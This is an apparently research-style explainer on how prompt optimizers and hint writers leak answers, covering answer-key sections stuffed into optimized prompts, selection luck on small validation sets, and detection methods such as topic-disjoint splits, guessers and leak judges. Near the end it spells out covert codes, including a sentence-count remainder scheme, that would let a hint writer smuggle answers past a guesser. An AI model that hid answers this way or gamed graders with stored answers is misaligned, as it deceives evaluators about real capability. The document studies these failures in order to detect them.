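A prefix that states its answers openly still works however many sentences are added, but it doesn't help with a question whose answer it doesn't contain. Scoring on held-out questions is therefore a natural way to check a prompt that serves a whole task. The result can be misleading, though, because a stored answer still helps when a new question closely resembles an old one, and a score can drop on new questions even when the prompt contains no answers.

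### How answers get into an optimized prompt

Most of the evidence comes from reflective prompt optimizers such as GEPA, in which a language model reads the reader's mistakes and rewrites the prompt to prevent them. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported in *GEPA* that this beat a standard form of reinforcement learning by 6% on average over six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer attempts by the reader. GEPA first tries each rewrite on the few training questions that prompted it, and at the end returns the candidate with the best validation score. Prompts that hold the top score on more individual validation questions are more likely to be chosen for further rewriting, so a prompt that does unusually well on some questions can be chosen despite a mediocre average.

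The reflection model, which writes the new version, sees the scores and, where the grader can provide them, comments such as an error message or the requirement that the answer missed. These comments can lead to copying, because the grader often has the correct answers and may reveal them. Suppose the reader reports that a piece of software supports 12 languages, and the comment says the correct number is 14. The reflection model can respond by adding a rule ("check every figure against the cited page") or a fact ("the software supports 14 languages"). Either one raises the score when GEPA first tests the rewrite, because that test uses the same questions the fact came from. The fact is useless on the validation questions, but if the rewrite also contains a good rule, the validation score rises and the fact stays in.

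One prompt that Agrawal and colleagues print shows how close insight and smuggled answers can be. It tells the reader to search for the wider region when a question asks about more than the small parish in the first document, and it gives the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011 as an example. The example probably comes from a training question. It does no harm because it illustrates a rule, but a prompt with fifty such examples and no rules would just be a list of answers.

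### An answer key that earned nothing

Lumer and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the rules from the facts. Their reader was a research agent built on GPT-5.4. One system prompt governed the part that plans and writes a report, and another governed the part that searches a fixed collection of news articles. GPT-5.5 served as the reflection model and could rewrite both. The reward for a report was

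reward = answer × (0.25 links + 0.30 relevance + 0.30 support + 0.15 numbering)

The first factor is 1 if the report contains the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, so a wrong answer scores zero. The terms in brackets measure how many of the cited links work, how many sources are about the claim, how many support it, and whether the citations are numbered properly.

Each question came from an article, and Lumer and colleagues kept all questions from the same article in the same set. They assigned 24 tasks on 12 topics to training, 24 tasks on 12 other topics to validation, and 500 tasks on a further 254 topics to the final test. This is a *topic-disjoint split*, meaning that no topic appears in more than one set.

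The search produced six new versions of the prompts, and the fourth performed best. It raised the average reward on the validation tasks from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On the test tasks, the reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107). The reward went up on 287 test tasks, fell on 147 and stayed the same on 66. The improvement carried over to the test tasks, but the validation results alone would have overstated it by a factor of 2.6.

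The optimizer seems to have raised its validation score with memorized answers, which would explain the difference. Together, the two winning prompts had grown from about 1,070 words to 3,600, and nearly half of that text was in sections with titles such as "Known Benchmark Facts", which listed training questions with their answers and source addresses. The first accepted rewrite already contained such a section. Across the seven candidates, including the original, validation reward rose with the share of text taken up by these sections (correlation 0.83).

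But the key could not have worked as a lookup table on the validation questions, because it held answers to training questions and no validation question shared a topic with any of them. Lumer and colleagues then checked whether the key helped even where lookup was possible. They ran the original and winning prompts on the 24 training questions and on 96 new questions about the same 12 topics. The winning prompt contained the answers to six of those topics word for word.

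| Questions | Number | Original | Winner | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 24 | 0.672 | 0.874 | 0.202 |
| Test, new topics | 500 | 0.702 | 0.781 | 0.079 |
| Training, topics in the key | 12 | 0.606 | 0.695 | 0.089 |
| Training, other topics | 12 | 0.783 | 0.874 | 0.090 |
| Fresh, topics in the key | 48 | 0.559 | 0.630 | 0.071 |
| Fresh, other training topics | 48 | 0.627 | 0.781 | 0.154 |

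Across all 24 training questions, the gain was 0.090, about the same as on topics the optimizer had never seen. The gain was no larger on the questions covered by the key than on the others.

Surprisingly, the reader had little use for a list of correct answers. With the original prompt, it already answered 22 of the 24 questions correctly by searching, and the winning prompt did not raise that number. A report with the right answer earned about 0.85 on average, so a key that corrected both remaining errors would have added only 0.07 to the average reward. Several entries in the key also differed from the grader's stored answers, which suggests that the reflection model had taken them from the reader's own reports. The rest of the reward depended on how well the citations supported the text, which a stored answer does little to improve.

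The numbers in the lower half of the table are also imprecise. The reader made one attempt at each question, and the change in reward varies widely between tasks. Its spread on the test set implies a standard error of about 0.09 for an average over 12 questions. The close match between 0.089 and 0.090 is therefore partly a coincidence, and a modest benefit from the key could have gone unnoticed. The unchanged rate of correct answers is better evidence, because a key's only direct effect is to supply answers. Lumer and colleagues also suggest that the key slightly hurt performance, because fresh questions on its topics gained less than the rest. That difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so the safer conclusion is that the key didn't help.

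Showing the optimizer the test questions raises the score much more when the reader has more errors to fix. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* includes a side experiment in which the reader answered yes or no to whether statements count as hearsay under American law. With the original prompt, it got 44 of 64 test statements right. With a prompt from an optimizer that never saw those statements, it got 47 right (73.4%). When the optimizer received the same 64 statements as feedback, the reader got 61 right (95.3%). This was a single run, and it doesn't show whether the prompt listed answers or contained rules tailored to the 64 cases. Either way, the reader got 14 more right because of what the optimizer had seen, so the null result for the research agent can't be assumed to hold for other tasks.

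### Removing the passage and measuring again

Finding answers in a prompt does not show that they caused its gain. In the research agent's prompts, the key and the useful rules entered through the same series of rewrites, so each grew as the score rose. To find out what a passage k contributes, one removes it and scores the reader again on the same questions:

contribution(q, k) = E[R(q, y) | q, z] − E[R(q, y) | q, z without k]

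It helps to test the effect of removing a passage on both old and new questions. A stored answer helps only on the questions it came from, while a good rule helps on both sets. Removing a passage also shortens the prompt, which can change the score by itself, so a careful tester would also try replacing the passage with harmless text of the same length.

Lumer and colleagues did half of this. They deleted the key sections and two citation examples that contained answers, leaving rules such as putting the answer first, giving each claim its own citation, and checking that the cited page supports it. On 100 test tasks, the average reward was 0.684 with the original prompt, 0.731 with the rules alone, and 0.767 with the full winning prompt. The rules accounted for 0.047 of the 0.083 gain, or 57%.

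Memorized answers can't explain the remaining 0.036, because they don't help on new topics. The deleted examples might have shown the reader what a good citation looks like, or the difference might be noise, since its 95% interval runs from −0.021 to 0.096. The interval for the rules alone, −0.011 to 0.106, also includes zero. Running all 500 test tasks would have narrowed these intervals to about 0.026 on either side, enough to distinguish either figure from zero if it held up. The experiment is also incomplete because nobody scored the key-free prompt on the training questions, where the key was most likely to matter.

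Analyzing many edits statistically is a weaker substitute for removing a passage and measuring the effect. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* compared 2,095 successive prompt revisions to find which kinds of edits were associated with changes in accuracy. Of 60 combinations of edit and task type, two remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Instructions to monitor one's own reasoning were associated with a gain of 6.2 points on step-by-step tasks, and redundant information with a loss of 6.0 points. Because optimizers usually change several things at once and add certain instructions in response to poor performance, the paper presents these results as associations. They can suggest which passages to remove, but they don't show what effect removal would have.

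Lumer and colleagues also varied the feedback that the reflection model received. In the main experiment, the feedback listed separately whether the links worked, whether the sources were relevant and whether they supported the claims. In a variant, the reflection model saw only the total reward. The average gain on 120 test tasks was 0.075 with itemized feedback and −0.021 with the total alone. A plausible explanation is that a comment such as "this page does not support the figure" suggests a general rule, while a score such as 0.61 doesn't show what to fix. However, each condition had only two runs. One of the runs with only the total reward found no improvement and kept the original prompt, so the negative average comes entirely from the other run.

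### The luckiest of several candidates

Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection, which could have inflated the validation score even if the key did not. The highest of several noisy scores is usually higher than the true value, and the generalization bounds allow for this kind of lucky fit.

Suppose a reader answers 70% of questions correctly, and six rewrites of its prompt don't change that accuracy. Each rewrite is scored on the same kind of validation set, with 24 questions. By chance, one might get 15 right and another 19. If their scores are independent, the best of the six will get 19.5 right on average, or 81%, and the optimizer will report a gain of 11 points. On new questions, that rewrite will average 70%, so the gain will disappear, even though no prompt contained an answer.

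The same thing happens when the rewrites really do help. If all six raise true accuracy to 75%, the winner will score about 86% on validation, an apparent gain of 16 points when the real gain is 5. Someone who assumed that every point lost on new questions came from memorized answers would wrongly attribute about two thirds of the apparent gain to cheating.

Part of the gap in the research agent experiment has nothing to do with how the winner was written. The winner scored 0.093 higher on validation than on the test, while the original prompt scored 0.030 lower. That low starting point accounts for a quarter of the 0.123 gap.

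Repeating the whole search with three different random seeds gave test gains of 0.079, 0.130 and 0.112. The validation gains were 0.202, 0.290 and 0.147, so the gap ranged from 0.034 to 0.160. The improvement is therefore fairly dependable, but the gap varies too much to be a usable measure of anything. Lumer and colleagues did not test the selection account directly, for example by enlarging the validation set or scoring each candidate several times. That account rests on the split, which excludes the key, and on the expectation that 24 tasks would produce luck of this size.

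Scores vary even when nobody changes the prompt. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, one reader solved four of 30 AIME problems on its first try and three on a second try with the same prompt. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, compared nine ways of informing the reflection model. The one that scored best on a set of graduate-level science questions got 66.4%, against 65.3% for the original prompt, but its search had kept the original prompt. The 1.1-point difference is therefore noise that remained after averaging three evaluations.

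Selection matters more when an optimizer runs repeatedly. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) optimized a mental-health chatbot's system prompt over eight cycles. In each cycle they randomly assigned users to the current prompt or one of up to three alternatives, then kept the version with the highest share of users who came back the next day. The measured improvements compound to 29.4%. When the researchers adjusted each winner's result toward the average of all the alternatives tested, with larger adjustments for noisier measurements, the total fell to 13.2%. More than half of the apparent improvement had come from choosing versions that scored well by luck. No copied answers were involved, since chatbot conversations have no answer key.

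Even held-out questions turn into another validation set if the tester compares six prompts on them and reports the best.

### Prompts that overfit without copying

A prompt can also overfit its training questions in the ordinary way, through rules that are true but narrow. A search for copied text won't detect this.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* checked for copying by searching the benchmark for any eight consecutive words from a prompt. Sixteen of the 19 prompts had no such overlap, and the other three shared only a stock mathematical phrase or a pattern of true-or-false options. The optimizer's instructions also forbade reusing any scenario, even with the names changed. Yet the gains still shrank between validation and test. Most of the shortfall came from tasks outside MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. On those tasks, the average gain fell from 15.0 points on validation to 8.9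 on test, while on MMLU it fell from 2.9 to 2.6.

On the hearsay task, one prompt lost most of its validation gain on the test statements. It had raised GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy from 76% to 96% on 25 validation statements, and it contained a sensible six-step legal procedure with no copied text. On 49 test statements, it corrected seven answers but made six correct answers wrong, for a net gain of one. Selecting among three rewrites explains part of the drop, but the optimizer also saw every validation statement whose result had changed, so it could adapt the procedure to those cases. This makes the validation score less independent than in the experiment by Lumer and colleagues, where the reflection model worked only from training tasks.

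An overlap check takes little compute and can run during the search. Lumer and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a prompt shares too many words with the training questions. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) describes a similar safeguard in a system where an optimizer improves the guidelines that a prompt-writing model follows. Without a constraint, the optimizer arrived at guidelines that led to prompts enforcing the reference answer. None of the guidelines told the prompt writer to copy the answer, but it sometimes leaked the answer by accident, and the optimizer favoured the guidelines under which this happened. The remedy was a detector built from phrases that typically announce an answer. It catches explicit leaks but can miss a prompt that narrows down the possible answers without using such a phrase.

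Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, tried to prevent narrow rules instead of copied strings. For a task that involves counting objects, they contrast the rule "list each item one by one before counting" with the rule that tomatoes count as vegetables. The first applies to every question and the second to a handful. They define the inefficiency of a prompt p as

I(p) = length in tokens × (1 − average scope)

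where the scope of a rule is the degree to which it is relevant to a typical question, from 0 to 1. A 100-token prompt whose rules have an average scope of 0.9 gets a value of 10, and a 400-token prompt with an average of 0.3 gets 280.

Nobody can measure scope exactly, so their optimizer, TextReg, never computes this number. A language model sorts each piece of feedback into general rules, patches for particular cases and matters of style, and keeps only the general rules. It also counts how often the same rule has come up before, as a sign that the rule is general. After each rewrite, the program checks whether the prompt has become much longer, and the language model judges whether the prompt's rules have become narrower. If so, the next rewrite gets an instruction to shorten or generalize.

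Fu and colleagues optimized prompts on puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven. They also optimized on one set of school arithmetic problems and tested on two others. TextReg's largest improvement over TextGrad, an earlier optimizer, was 11.8 points, on five-object logic puzzles with Phi-3.5-Mini as the reader. On those puzzles, a plain instruction to reason step by step scored 57.0%, TextReg 57.9% and TextGrad 46.1%, so most of TextReg's advantage came from avoiding the harm TextGrad did. In other cases TextReg also clearly beat the plain instruction. On seven-object puzzles about tracking swaps, Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.5% with the plain instruction, 66.7% with TextGrad and 76.6% with TextReg. All of these readers differed from the one used in the optimization, so a loss could come from the new reader as well as from the new puzzles.

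An optimizer can sometimes detect this problem on its own. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) let a language model choose which prompts to test and when. On AIME problems, the model added advice for particular areas of mathematics to the prompt, and training accuracy rose from 60% to 66.7%. Validation accuracy was 50.2%, compared with 51.1% for the original prompt. That difference is only two of 225 attempts, so the advice probably did no harm, but the training gain did not carry over. The model noted that such additions helped only in training and spent the rest of the run removing them.

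Li and colleagues' optimizer normally saw only the overall validation score. When they let it read the reader's work on each validation problem, test accuracy fell from 52% to about 50%. The difference is small for a test of 30 problems, each tried five times, but it fits the hearsay result. The validation score becomes a worse predictor of performance on new questions as the optimizer sees more of the validation questions.

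Zhou and Cheng tested a reflection model that was given only the task description and the current prompt, with no questions. The search kept or dropped its proposals based on the reader's scores. This raised average test accuracy on five tasks from 45.9% to 50.4%. A reflection model given a random mixture of successes and failures reached 49.6%. One given only failures reached 53.9%, mostly because accuracy doubled on a single mathematics task. A model that sees no questions cannot copy their answers, so its gain is a rough estimate of how much general instructions and selection can add on their own. The average gain of 4.5 points comes from one search per task, so it would need repeating before anyone relied on it.

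### Why a random split is not enough

Most experiments split their questions at random into training and test sets. No question appears in both sets, but closely related questions often do. Suppose an article about a central bank is the source for the questions "When did the bank raise its rate?" and "What did the bank do on 4 May?" If the first is in the training set and the second is in the test set, a prompt that stores the answer to the first also contains the answer to the second. The second question is new to the optimizer, but the writer could still have put its answer into the prompt, so a gain on it is not evidence of insight.

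How much this matters depends on how many test tasks share a topic with a training task. The 548 tasks in the experiment by Lumer and colleagues cover 278 topics, or about two tasks each. If they had drawn the 24 training tasks at random, only about 20 of the 500 test tasks would have shared a topic with one of them, too few to change the result much. If they had used half of the tasks for training, about half of the test tasks would have shared a topic with a training task. A random split is most misleading when the training set is large and the topics are few, as in a benchmark that generates hundreds of problems from a dozen templates.

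The right way to group questions depends on what a prompt could store. It makes sense to group news questions by article, generated mathematics problems by template, and questions about a company's documents perhaps by client or product. Lumer and colleagues expect more memorization in narrow fields where the same names recur, and recommend separating questions in those fields by name or source.

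A stored fact may be what the user wants. If every future question concerns the same central bank, a prompt that contains the bank's policy dates is useful, at least until the dates change. A split by topic would miss this benefit because it measures only whether the prompt improves how the reader works on unfamiliar material, not whether the prompt is worth using.

A split can also be too wide. The advice to express everything through the sum and the product helps with many equations in two unknowns but not with geometry, and its failure there would not make it a leak. The test questions should be solvable by the same method but not by any stored answer. The five- and seven-object puzzles used by Fu and colleagues meet this condition well, because the larger puzzles have different answers but require the same kind of reasoning.

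All of this concerns prompts that stay fixed while the questions change. A topic-disjoint split can show whether a hint writer stored the training answers in its weights, but not whether it solves each new question itself and passes on the answer.

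## Answering from the text alone, without the question

A writer that solves each new question itself can put the answer into a fresh hint every time, so scores on held-out questions won't expose it. The hint itself might. The simplest check is to hide the question, show a model only the hint and ask for the answer. If this model, the guesser, is right more often than it would be without the hint, the text gives away at least part of the answer:

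recovery(z) = P(guesser correct | z) − P(guesser correct | no hint)

Here z is the hint, and the second term is the rate of lucky guesses. That rate is close to zero when the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and about 25% when the question has four options.

In the example of x + y = 7 and x³ + y³ = 133, any guesser that can count primes can get 29 from the remark that the result is the tenth prime number. It cannot work out the answer from the advice to express everything through the sum and the product, or from the instruction to put the final number in a box. The test therefore catches the leak but cannot tell insight from a formatting quirk. It can also raise a false alarm when the guesser has memorized a benchmark, because a hint that mentions the divisors of 2025 may be enough for the guesser to recognize the problem and recall the published answer.

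### An abstraction writer and its solver

Qu and colleagues used this check while building RLAD, which trains a writer and a reader together on mathematics problems. The writer produces *abstractions*, short notes on a useful technique, a lemma or a common mistake. To create examples for the writer to learn from, they had Qwen3 models attempt each training problem and o4-mini, a stronger model, summarize what was useful in the attempts. They then gave the base model each abstraction without its problem and sampled 16 answers, none of which was correct. They also dropped abstractions that failed to raise a weaker model's success rate, and trained the writer to imitate the rest.

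Sixteen wrong answers per abstraction are stronger evidence about the whole set than about any single abstraction. An abstraction that gave away its answer in one attempt out of ten would still pass 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶), but if leaks of that size were common, some would have shown up across so many abstractions. The more important limitation is that the check covered o4-mini's abstractions, which were written before the writer had any reward to gain from leaking.

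During reinforcement learning, when the writer was rewarded for the solver's accuracy, Qu and colleagues relied on their instruction to the writer not to reveal the solution and on a *leak judge*, a model that checks the text for the answer. A judge that knows the correct answer has an advantage over a guesser because it can look for disguised forms of that answer. But it has to recognize the disguise to catch the leak, whereas a guesser only has to answer correctly.

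Another problem with joint training was that the solver could learn to ignore the abstractions. Qu and colleagues therefore mixed in problems without an abstraction and gave the solver zero reward on these, even for correct answers. A KL penalty kept its behaviour close to that of the original model. Any improvement unrelated to the abstractions would also change the solver's answers to the problems without them, where it would incur the penalty and get no reward, so the solver had to use the abstractions to increase its reward.

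The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025, in percent. DAPO is a standard reinforcement learning method, which trained the same model without abstractions.

| Solver | No abstraction | Average of four abstractions | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.75 | 36.25 | 40.00 |
| Trained with DAPO | 37.92 | 34.90 | 39.79 |
| Trained with RLAD | 38.04 | 42.45 | 48.33 |

The fair measure of the gain is the 4.4-point rise from 38.04 to 42.45. The last column shows results for the best abstraction, chosen after seeing the results, so it includes some luck. On two other sets of problems, the average abstraction added only 1.3 and 1.1 points. The special reward rule also seems to matter less than Qu and colleagues suggest. In their comparison of variants, adding it raised accuracy with abstractions from 36.5% to 37.5%, while training on easy problems before harder ones raised it from 37.5%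 to 42.5%.

The best evidence against leaking is that the trained writer's abstractions also helped o4-mini, a stronger model than the writer. With them, o4-mini's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 80.4% to 85.8%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts rose from 84.8% to 90.0%. To produce this gain by leaking answers, the writer would have had to solve problems that o4-mini often got wrong. It may have done so for a few problems, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gain. The two models are also unlikely to have shared a private code, because o4-mini took no part in the joint training, although the writer had learned its style from o4-mini's own abstractions.

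### Guessing among four options

Multiple-choice questions need a more careful baseline, because the options alone can favour one answer. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) compared guessers that saw only the options with guessers that saw the options and the hint. Their readers answer questions about photographs. The writer, a small model, uses the photograph and the question to predict how the reader is likely to go wrong, then writes a hint of up to three short pieces of advice. On A-OKVQA, whose questions require everyday knowledge, the hints raised accuracy from 78.3% to 84.3% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, from 82.9% to 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and from 84.4% to 88.1% for GPT-5 Nano.

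The writer learned from hints written by GPT-5, which knew the correct answer and had seen the reader's mistake. A second copy of GPT-5 edited the hints to remove direct leaks and certain-sounding language, and to make sure each hint contrasted two plausible answers. The editor revised 8.4% of the first proposals, and 2.6% of all proposals still broke a rule at the end and were dropped. These figures cover every rule, so the share of violations that were leaks is unknown.

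The writer doesn't see the correct answer at test time, but it can still work out an answer and pass it on. Hou and colleagues found that an untrained version of their writer did this on 72 of 1,145 questions, giving hints that clearly leaned toward one option despite instructions not to. The option was the model's own guess and could be wrong. They also read 100 random hints from the trained writer next to the questions and options, and found none that stated or entailed the correct answer.

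They then trained three kinds of guesser on the benchmark's training questions. All three used MiniLM, a small network that turns sentences into lists of numbers. For two of them, they trained only a classifier on top of MiniLM, and for the third they trained MiniLM as well. The table shows how often each kind of guesser picked the right option, in percent. Chance is 25%.

| Guesser | Options only | With Claude's hints | With Gemini's hints | With GPT-5 Nano's hints |
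|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 24.6 | 22.4 | 23.7 | 26.1 |
| Small network | 25.7 | 23.6 | 23.4 | 23.5 |
| MiniLM trained as well | 27.4 | 28.6 | 23.9 | 30.5 |

No hint produced a statistically significant improvement. But the 95% interval for the highest figure is 22.9% to 37.3%, and the hints added only 3.8 points to GPT-5 Nano's score, so this guesser could have missed a leak large enough to explain the whole gain. The other two guessers gave narrower intervals, but a linear classifier on fixed sentence features can detect only simple patterns.

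One hint that Hou and colleagues print shows what a better guesser might find. The photograph shows three people in a red vehicle with a fire department's name on it, and the options are visitors, customers, firefighters and passengers. Claude 4.5 Haiku first answered "firefighters". The hint was to check for uniforms or "casual summer clothes and sunglasses", and to focus on the people rather than the writing on the truck. With this hint, it answered "visitors", which is correct. Someone who saw only the options and the hint would probably choose "visitors" too, because the description of the clothes is suspiciously detailed and the hint discounts the evidence for firefighters. MiniLM is unlikely to make that inference, but a current language model could. Using one as the guesser, and planting answers in some hints to see how many it finds, would make the audit much more convincing.

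### Scoring the overlap with the answer

Running a guesser on every candidate text is expensive, so some systems use a cheaper substitute that measures how much of the answer the text copies. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* does this in AGOPS, its system for improving prompt-writing guidelines. The prompt writer receives a question with missing details, together with a reference answer, and writes a complete prompt. The reader sees only that prompt. The leakage score is

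leakage = |(P ∩ A) \ Q| / |A \ Q|

where P, A and Q are the sets of six-character sequences in the prompt, the reference answer and the original question. The backslash removes everything the question already contained. The score is therefore the share of the answer's own wording that reappears in the prompt.

Some overlap is legitimate, because a complete question and its worked solution share names and numbers. AGOPS therefore sets its threshold at the score that 99% of the complete prompts supplied with each benchmark stay below. This is between 0.25 and 0.45, depending on the benchmark. The threshold rejected between 3.1% and 10.0% of prompts written without an optimized guideline. A second filter for phrases such as "the best option is" raised the rejection rate for medical questions from 6.7% to 18.0%, but made no difference for programming tasks. If a prompt fails, the writer gets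 up to eight attempts, and if all of them fail, the reader receives the original incomplete question.

The phrase filter catches some short copies that the score misses. Suppose a worked solution contains 300 six-character sequences that are not in the question. A prompt that copies half of the solution scores 0.5 and fails. A prompt that copies only the conclusion may share three sequences, so it scores 0.01 and passes unless it uses one of the listed phrases. A paraphrase of the whole solution can pass both filters.

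For programming tasks, paraphrase may explain a good part of the gain. Under one of the guidelines AGOPS produced for these tasks, the prompt writer describes the exact logic of the reference program, including its loops and early exits. The resulting prompt can contain the whole program in ordinary English while sharing little text with the code. With such prompts, GPT-4.1-mini solved 87.6% of the tasks, compared with 77.0% with the benchmark's own complete descriptions.

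The paper attributes this to incomplete descriptions in the benchmark. In one task, the grader requires the program to return "None" for an empty string, as the reference program does, but the description doesn't mention this. A prompt that mentions it supplies a missing requirement and also reveals part of the reference program. Both explanations are plausible, and measuring a prompt's overlap with the answer can't distinguish them.

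The paper also reports a stronger check on the finished prompts. GPT-4.1-mini was given the incomplete question and the new prompt and tried to reproduce the reference answer. Its answers to the mathematical and medical questions were about as close to the reference as those it gave with the benchmark's complete prompts, and its answers to the programming questions were closer. Comparing against legitimate prompts is a good idea for any text-only test, because it shows how much a text must reveal about the answer to serve its purpose.

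### Adjusting the gain for leaks

One can also keep leaky texts and correct the score, instead of rejecting them. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* for explanations that a model gives for its own predictions. An observer tries to predict the model's output, first from the input alone and then with the explanation added. A good explanation should improve the observer's predictions, but an explanation that simply names the output also improves them, so the raw gain has the same weakness as a hint writer's reward.

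For each item i, let c be 1 if the observer predicts the output correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The example's gain is

dᵢ = c(input, explanation) − c(input)

and the item counts as leaking if the observer is right with the explanation alone. The adjusted score averages the gain within each group, then averages the two groups with equal weight:

LAS = ½ (mean of dᵢ over leaking items + mean of dᵢ over clean items)

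Suppose 80 of 100 items leak and gain 40 points on average, and the 20 clean items gain 5. The raw gain is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 5 = 33 points. The adjusted score is (40 + 5) / 2 = 22.5 points.

The adjustment can reveal harm that the raw score hides. In the experiments, the observer was a T5 language model, trained with the input or the explanation randomly removed so that it could work with either alone. One model wrote its explanations without reference to its own prediction. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the observer predicted that model's output 93.7% of the time with the explanations, yet the adjusted score was −15.8 because the explanations that didn't leak had misled the observer.

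However, the adjustment does not remove the leaks from the score. In the worked example, leaking items still supply 20 of the 22.5 points. When an explanation gives the output away, the observer usually gets it right, so the gain in that group mostly reflects how often the observer was wrong without the explanation. A writer could score well there by naming the output on hard items. The clean group's 5-point gain is a better measure of the hints than the combined score, so it makes sense to report the two groups separately.

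The clean group can still contain leaks if the observer misses them. Three of the researchers took the observer's role on 600 items. They predicted the output from the explanation alone in 87 of the 214 cases that T5 had marked as clean (41%), and failed to do so in 45 of the 386 that T5 had marked as leaking. A stronger observer would have moved many items to the leaking group.

Asking people to rate the explanations doesn't solve the problem, because crowdworkers preferred leaky ones. Their ratings were more closely related to whether T5 could predict the output from the explanation alone than to whether the explanation helped.

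Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, objected that the adjusted score breaks down when leaks are very common. If every explanation leaks, the score is undefined because there is no clean group. If all but one leak, the clean one determines half of the score. With 99 leaking items that gain 40 points on average, the score is 70 if the explanation corrects the observer on the clean item, 20 if it changes nothing, and −30 if it misleads the observer. Real data can come close to this. Hase and colleagues estimate that explanations written by people leak about 85% of the time on CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions, and about 97% on e-SNLI, which adds explanations to SNLI.

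### Taking the explanations away before the test

Pruthi and colleagues instead propose showing explanations only during training. They compare this to applying to graduate school. An applicant who studies past applications and the committee's decisions will predict future decisions better if the committee also explained its reasons. The explanation "we admitted this person" adds nothing, because the applicant already knows the decision.

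In their experiments, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model from examples labeled with the teacher's outputs. A second copy of the student also sees explanations during training. Both then predict the teacher's outputs on new inputs without explanations, and the difference in their accuracy measures the value of the explanations. An explanation that leaks the answer can't directly raise the test score, because neither copy sees explanations during the test.

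The teacher classified film reviews as positive or negative, and each explanation highlighted 10% of a review's words. To test their method, Pruthi and colleagues included a trivial code that highlighted the first tenth of every positive review and the second tenth of every negative one. This code would get a perfect score under some methods that show explanations at test time. Under theirs, it lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 82.8% for a student trained on 1,000 reviews, because it drew the student's attention to irrelevant words. Highlighting the words to which the teacher's own attention gave the most weight raised accuracy to 93.9%.

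One result from Pruthi and colleagues doesn't fit their conclusion that trivial explanations do no better than no explanations. A simpler student trained on 4,000 reviews scored 71.1% without explanations and 77.4% with the code. But it scored 75.8% with random highlights, so most of the increase probably came from having an additional task to learn. A careful comparison should therefore test random explanations as well as no explanations.

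Another way to cheat would be to put the teacher's internal weights in the explanation, which would let a student copy the teacher exactly. Pruthi and colleagues guard against this by allowing only forms of explanation that people can understand and by using students with different designs.

The results for RLAD allow a similar comparison for hints. Without abstractions at test time, the solver trained with them scored 38.04% on AIME 2025, and the one trained with DAPO scored 37.92%. On the other two sets of problems, it was ahead by 1.9 and 0.8 points. So, at least on AIME, the solver learned little from the abstractions that it could use without them. This doesn't mean that the abstractions leaked answers, because RLAD trained the solver to rely on the text, and good advice about one problem may not help with another.

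The method requires a reader that the tester can train, which excludes many commercial models. It also gives one number for a whole collection of texts, so a tester who wants to know whether a particular hint contains the answer still has to examine that hint.

### Hints that need the question to decode

A hint can mean nothing by itself and still give the answer away once the reader has the question. Suppose the hint for x + y = 7 and x³ + y³ = 133 is "Take the first number in the question, multiply it by four and add one." A guesser without the question doesn't have the first number. The reader computes 4 × 7 + 1 = 29 and gets the right answer without doing any algebra. The text-only test misses this leak because the answer can't be recovered from the hint alone, and an overlap score misses it because the hint contains no copied text.

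A code can hide the answer in a hint so that the hint reveals nothing about it without the question. Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options, numbered 0 to 3. The writer divides the number of words in the question by four and keeps the remainder. It then chooses the number of sentences in its hint so that the remainder plus the number of sentences, divided by four, leaves the number of the right option as the new remainder. For example, a 23-word question leaves a remainder of 3. If the right option is number 1, the writer uses two sentences, because 3 + 2 = 5, which leaves a remainder of 1. As long as the question remainders are evenly spread, a two-sentence hint is equally likely to go with any of the four options. The hint and the question together provide both bits needed to identify the answer, but the hint alone provides neither, so even a very capable guesser can't do better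 than chance without the question.

The sentence code works only if the writer and reader have agreed on it, but any reader that can do arithmetic can use the instruction about multiplying by four. Reducing the writer's reward whenever a guesser succeeds gives the writer an incentive to look for hints of this kind.

The guesser therefore needs the question too, but then it may simply solve the problem. One way to prevent this is to require an immediate answer, without any working. The advice about sums and products should then help very little, because the guesser still has to do the algebra, while an instruction to multiply by four and add one should help a great deal. A leak judge that sees the question, the hint and the answer could also detect that the hint produces 29 through steps unrelated to the problem. Changing the numbers is an even simpler check. For x + y = 5 and x³ + y³ = 35,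 the same hint gives 21, but the answer is 13.

### When a partial result becomes the answer

Most doubtful hints are less devious. They contain a correct intermediate result, and the difficulty is to decide how much of the solution a hint may include. The following hints for the original problem give away more and more:

| Hint | What a guesser gets without the question | What the reader still has to do |
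|---|---|---|
| Use the sum and the product | nothing | find xy, then x² + y² |
| Expand (x + y)³ to find xy | nothing | carry out the expansion, then find x² + y² |
| xy = 10 | nothing | calculate 7² − 2 × 10 |
| The answer is 49 − 20 | 29 | subtract |
| The answer is 29 | 29 | nothing |

The text-only test draws the line between help and the answer after the third hint and before the fourth, which is too late. Finding the value of xy is most of the work, and a reader that has it needs only one familiar identity to finish. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that accuracy rises smoothly as a model sees more of a solution, so there is no obvious point at which help becomes the answer.

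It is more useful to draw the line between the second and third hints. The second, to expand (x + y)³, counts as insight because it also works for x + y = 5 and x³ + y³ = 35. The third doesn't, since xy = 10 is false for those equations. A tester could enforce this by forbidding any value that the writer had to calculate from the question. The abstractions in RLAD often illustrate a technique with different numbers, so they can be concrete without doing part of the reader's calculation.

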